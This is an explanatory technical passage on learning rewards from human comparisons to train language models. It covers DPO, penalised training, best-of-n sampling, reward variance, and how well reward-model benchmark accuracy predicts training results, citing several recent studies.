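Some mistaken estimates do no harm. A rater who underestimates everything by the same amount or proportion still ranks all policies correctly. Under the same-optimum criterion, estimates can be wrong in many more ways, as long as the best policies still rank highest.

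The natural remedy is to give the learner a model of what raters can see and what they conclude from it. The raters' beliefs then become part of the behavioural model, and *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies how to model them. If the model includes the fact that the rater can't see inside the cupboard, the learner can give less weight to the rater's approval of a clean-looking hall.

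Some ambiguity may remain even if this model is exactly right. Suppose the rater thinks there is a 50% chance that the cupboard is a mess, whatever the camera shows. How much the rater would mind a messy cupboard then shifts every estimate by the same amount, so it cancels out of every comparison. More comparisons through the same camera won't reveal it, but a few made with the cupboard door open would.

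## What must be recovered to train a language model

Training a language model from human comparisons is a much simpler decision problem than maintaining a bus or planning patrols. The prompt x is the state and the whole response y is the action. The task ends after that one action, so the problem needs no transition function or discount factor. The language model is the policy, and π(y | x) is the probability that it answers x with y.

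Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure. Developers first fine-tune a model on good examples, which gives them a reference model, π_ref. They sample pairs of responses from it and ask people which response in each pair is better. Then they fit a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a score r(x, y), on the assumption that people follow the Bradley-Terry formula:

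P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

This is the familiar judge with Boltzmann noise, comparing single actions with β = 1. Finally, the developers train the language model to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the trained model's own responses, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The penalty keeps the trained model's responses within the range that the reward model can score accurately and stops the trained model from settling on a single high-scoring answer.

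The best policy for this objective has a simple form, which takes three steps to derive:

1. For a given prompt, the objective equals −λ times the average of log( π(y | x) / [π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ)] ).
2. The expression in square brackets adds up to some number Z(x) over all responses. Dividing it by Z(x) gives a proper policy, π⋆, and the objective becomes λ log Z(x) − λ KL(π ‖ π⋆).
3. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π = π⋆.

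The optimum is therefore π⋆(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x).

### Adding a number to every answer

Rafailov and colleagues count two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, so that r(x, y) − r'(x, y) = f(x). They prove that equivalent rewards predict the same comparisons and have the same optimal policy under the penalised objective. In both formulas, adding f(x) to the reward multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels. For example, adding 5 to the reward for every possible answer to a question doesn't change how the optimal model answers it. Potential shaping reduces to adding such a function when a task has only one step.

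The converses also hold if the reference model can produce every response. The difference between two responses' rewards can be calculated from either the log-odds of a comparison between them or the trained model's probabilities. Comparisons therefore fail to determine exactly those features of the reward that have no effect on penalised training.

Because the ambiguity of the data matches the criterion exactly here, Skalse and Abate's lemma on misspecification implies that the learner has no margin for error in its assumptions about people. If people choose more randomly than the developers assume, with β = 0.5 instead of 1, the learned reward is half the true one, and training proceeds as if λ had doubled. Developers can undo this by halving λ, but only if people are equally noisy on every prompt. If raters judge recipes carefully and legal advice carelessly, no single λ is right for both.

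Direct preference optimization (DPO) relies on this equivalence. Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives

r(x, y) = λ log( π⋆(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + λ log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so dropping it gives an equivalent reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every group of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward of the remaining form. Choosing that reward is a normalisation, like the econometricians' anchor action. With three possible answers, a uniform reference model and λ = 1, the reward of this form in A's group is (0.28, 0.18, −0.72), which is A with 0.72 subtracted from each entry. Developers can therefore put the logarithm into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjust the language model until it makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, without fitting a separate reward model.

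The arbitrary f(x) does matter when developers combine several reward models, as *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out. A cautious developer might score each answer by the lower of two models' rewards. If the models give three answers rewards of (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0, 0.9), the result is (1, 0, 0), which credits only the answer both models score highly. But the first model could equally well have learned (11, 10.9, 10). It would then have no influence, because the lower score would always come from the second model. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this by adding a small penalty during fitting that pulls the rewards for the two answers in each pair towards a sum of zero.

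### Responses that the reference model never gives

The theorem behind DPO assumes that the reference model gives every response a positive probability. If a response has probability zero under the reference model, it also has probability zero at the penalised optimum, whatever its reward, because any policy that could produce it would incur an infinite penalty. Two reward functions can therefore differ by any amount on that response and still lead to the same trained model. If all the compared responses are sampled from the reference model, the comparisons also contain no information about that response. The difference matters only if someone uses the reward to train another model that does produce the response.

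Unlike a response that never occurs at first, a very rare one can still dominate at the penalised optimum if the reward model overrates it and λ is small, as with the canteen's third dish.

Real training may stop long before that. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of responses that score above the model's current average. They prove that errors on improbable responses have little effect for a limited time, even if the algorithm uses every response instead of sampling a few. Their analysis covers a simplified model with one prompt and no penalty.

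The theorem provides little assurance about long training runs, because its requirements become much stricter as training time increases. Suppose two rewards differ by at most 2, and only on a set of rare responses, and the features that describe each response have length at most 1. The theorem guarantees that the two trained models' probabilities stay within one percentage point of each other for one unit of training time if the rare responses start with a total probability below about one in 2 million. For two units, the limit is about one in 50 billion.

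### Order and size

A learned reward can be used without training the language model on it. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to each prompt from the unchanged model and returns the one with the highest learned reward. This procedure only compares scores, so any change to the reward that preserves the ranking of responses to each prompt leaves the result unchanged.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with true rewards A = (1, 0.9, 0), and the reference model gives each answer with equal probability. The table compares what happens when the learned reward is A, C = (10, 9, 0) or D = (1, 0.1, 0), with λ = 1 for penalised training.

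| Learned reward | Answers from best-of-2 | Answers after penalised training | Average true reward after training | The same, minus the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56, 0.33, 0.11 | 0.44, 0.40, 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.56, 0.33, 0.11 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| D | 0.56, 0.33, 0.11 | 0.56, 0.23, 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The three rewards are interchangeable for best-of-n. B = (1, 0, 0.9) has the same best answer but is not interchangeable with them, because best-of-n with B picks the wrong answer whenever the sample contains only the second and third answers. Best-of-n therefore requires a criterion stronger than same-optimum but weaker than same-ordering. The reward must correctly order the single responses to each prompt, but it doesn't have to correctly order mixtures of them.

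Penalised training produces three different models. Whether training on C is a mistake depends on the purpose of the penalty. If staying close to the reference model is valuable in itself, for instance because it preserves variety, training on C is worse than not training, since the untrained model scores 0.63. If the penalty is only a precaution against errors in the reward, training on C does no harm here, because it gives the highest true reward.

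Raising λ to 10 makes training on C identical to training on A. No value of λ does this for D, because D puts the large gap between the first two answers instead of the last two. A developer who can tune λ therefore needs to recover the reward only up to an added function of the prompt and one positive factor shared by all prompts. For one-step tasks, this is equivalent to the same-ordering criterion. If λ is fixed in advance, the developer must also recover the factor.

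### The case for order alone

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. They reason that because its purpose is to identify good responses, it is enough to learn the true reward up to any increasing transformation. They see no need to solve the harder problem of estimating how often people prefer one response to another.

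Human judgements are noisy, so a reward model can only be checked against imperfect labels. Sun and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when two responses are closer in quality. They prove that a model that agrees with nearly all the labels also puts nearly all pairs in the right order, if most pairs differ enough in quality for people to judge them reliably.

This allows a simpler way of fitting rewards than modelling each comparison. One can train an ordinary classifier to predict, from a response alone, whether it won its comparison, and use the log-odds of winning as the reward. If raters with reward A compare each pair of the three answers equally often, the answers win 62.8%, 59.3% and 27.9% of their comparisons. Shifted so that the last entry is zero, the log-odds are (1.47, 1.33, 0). The order is right, but the gaps are about one and a half times as large as in A. Penalised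 training on this reward gives probabilities of 0.48, 0.41 and 0.11 instead of 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16, while best-of-n gives the same results as before.

Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry models in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two sets of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing reward models supplied the labels in place of human raters, with simulated error rates from 5% to 38%. The classifiers generally led to better responses and were more robust to wrong labels, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

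Every run measured success by best-of-500 sampling, partly because training a separate language model for each of 12,000 set-ups would have cost too much. Best-of-n sampling depends only on the order of the rewards, so the experiments show that classifiers can learn this order well, but they don't test whether the order is enough for penalised training. The formula for the optimum shows that it isn't.

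Sun and colleagues also tried comparing responses to different prompts. Such comparisons reveal how the function f(x) varies between prompts. Neither best-of-n nor penalised training needs this information, but the comparisons still improved the results, probably because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so raters make fewer mistakes. The gain was largest when the two responses to the same prompt were of similar quality. Human raters may find it much harder than a reward model does to compare a good poem with a good answer about tax, but the experiments didn't test this.

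### Learning at different speeds

The formula for the optimum describes where training would end up, but developers usually stop after a few passes through their prompts. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study how quickly the true reward rises during training. They find that the speed depends on the reward variance, which is how much the learned reward varies across the responses the model currently tends to give. If the reward model scores all likely responses nearly the same, training gets little signal about which to favor. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power of −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this lower bound ten times as long.

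A perfect order doesn't prevent low variance. Take two language models with the following starting probabilities for the three answers, and train each of them on A or D:

| Starting probabilities | Variance under A | Variance under D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.495, 0.495, 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.203 |
| 0.01, 0.495, 0.495 | 0.203 | 0.011 |

The first language model mostly gives the first two answers, and D's rewards for these answers differ much more than A's. In the simplest version of policy gradient, an answer's score, which determines its probability, grows at a rate equal to that probability times the amount by which the answer's reward exceeds the average. For the first answer, this rate is 0.03 under A and 0.23 under D. Training on D therefore starts almost eight times faster, even when A is the true reward. For the second language model, A has the higher variance. Razin and colleagues prove a general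 version of this result, in which each of two reward models leads to fast training for some starting models and arbitrarily slow training for others.

They also prove that training a language model with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training it with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly. The inaccurate reward model only has to score one very good response much higher than all the others.

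In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. They used an existing reward model as the true reward and fitted five others to its judgements. The five differed in how many of their training pairs were on-policy, meaning that the language model itself had written the responses. A sixth reward model kept the true order of all responses but gave them scores that were closer together. The researchers put all the rewards on a common scale before comparing them.

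| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to on-policy pairs only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Fitted to other pairs only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. The rise in true reward after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the rise best, with a correlation of 0.94. The correlation with accuracy was negative because the experiment deliberately included a slow but perfectly accurate model, and Razin and colleagues note that other collections of reward models can give a different result.

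Early in training, one of the fitted rewards worked better than the true reward. How fast a reward trains the model is therefore separate from how well it captures what people want, and training could be slow even with a learned reward that met the strictest criterion, numerical equality. Accuracy still matters in longer training. With the fitted rewards, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall, and more accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward while moving less from the reference model. Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, so they agree with Sun and colleagues on that point.

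### Errors that speed up training

Shang and colleagues go further and show that getting the order wrong can help. A prompt might have one excellent response worth 1, one mediocre response worth 0.8, and many bad ones worth −1. Suppose the model gives the excellent response 1% of the time and the mediocre one 30% of the time. Both are better than average, but the mediocre one's score at first grows about 26 times as fast because it is so much more common. Training on these correct values soon makes the model give the mediocre response almost every time, and it then takes very long to find the excellent one.

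If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, only the excellent response is above average, and training moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large when the excellent response is rare enough at the start. The wrong reward doesn't even order single responses correctly, since it ties the mediocre response with the bad ones.

An experiment tested the idea on prompts with two formatting rules, one easy for the language model and one hard. Giving half a point for each rule sometimes led the model to learn only the easy one, while giving a point only for satisfying both led it to learn both. In other cases, the model learned both rules quickly with half points and failed to learn both without them. Withholding partial credit therefore depends on the model already satisfying every rule occasionally. The theorem also concerns only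 speed, and a reward that treats mediocre answers as terrible would be a bad guide if the excellent answer were unavailable.

### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which it gives the better response the higher score. An accuracy of 100% means the model orders every test pair correctly, but a slightly lower accuracy guarantees little. Suppose a reward model ranks sixteen responses correctly except that it puts the worst one first. It orders 105 of the 120 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 87.5%, but best-of-16 sampling then returns the worst response. Accuracy, like regression error, is an average over test data, so it can be high even when the model makes the few mistakes that an optimiser will exploit.

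Actual reward models seldom fail in such a clear-cut way, and accuracy can predict best-of-n results well. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test in which reward models usually have to pick the one correct response out of four. The paper scored 113 reward models on this test, then used each to choose among 16 responses on tasks in mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other areas. The correlation between the two results was 0.87. The correlation can be much weaker for other tests. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports a rank correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-n results, compared with 0.09 for two older personalised benchmarks.

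One part of *RewardBench 2* tests how far apart a model scores answers, as well as how it ranks them. It uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and gives a model credit when the gap between its scores for correct and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among its scores for correct ones. If the first two of our three answers are correct and the third is wrong, A passes this test and D fails.

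Accuracy predicts the results of training much less well. Malik and colleagues trained a language model with 17 different reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy gradient method. Very low benchmark scores predicted poor results, but among the reward models that suited the language model, scores from about 50 to 68 led to roughly the same performance. Reward models built on a different base model from the one being trained often did badly despite high scores. They conclude that accuracy is a prerequisite for good training but "not sufficient", and advise developers to copy the recipe of a top-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

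Earlier, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had also found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, still describes the relationship between reward model accuracy and performance after training as poorly understood.

Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting rise in true reward stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. They also tried a modified accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse responses all score below the language model's current average, since training makes such responses less likely anyway. This usually predicted the results better, but the correlations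 remained below 0.4. Like Razin and colleagues, they used another reward model in place of human preferences.

Part of the problem may be that reward models can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing a response. The first scored 87.9% on *RewardBench 2* and the second 88.5%, and their scores were equally close on two other benchmarks. When Lai and colleagues used each to train a copy of the same language model, the learned reward rose steadily in both cases. The copy trained with the first reward model kept improving, but the second copy's performance on other tests collapsed.

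When its verdict on *RewardBench 2* was correct, the second reward model gave reasons that didn't match a reference explanation 37% of the time, compared with 20% for the first. If someone's presentation had gone badly, for example, it might prefer a comforting reply because that reply used bullet points. Comfort and bullet points occur together in the test data, but a language model in training can produce bullet points without comfort. This plausibly explains the collapse, but a comparison of two reward models can't establish it, and another language model both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reasons matched them.

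Eisenstein and colleagues showed in 2023 that reward models with similar accuracy can prefer different responses. They trained five copies of a base model that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human judgements. At the largest model size, the 25 resulting reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out comparisons of summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models from different base copies scored the same 16 responses, they ranked different ones first more than half the time. After a language model was trained on one of the rewards, the reward models agreed even less about its responses, especially when the penalty for departing from the initial language model was weak.

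Averaging five such reward models gave better results than using one, especially when the five came from different base copies. Averaging couldn't correct errors that all five shared, such as a high score for a long-winded reply that didn't answer the question. Agreement between reward models is therefore as limited a test as accuracy, and developers learn more by having people judge the trained model's responses.
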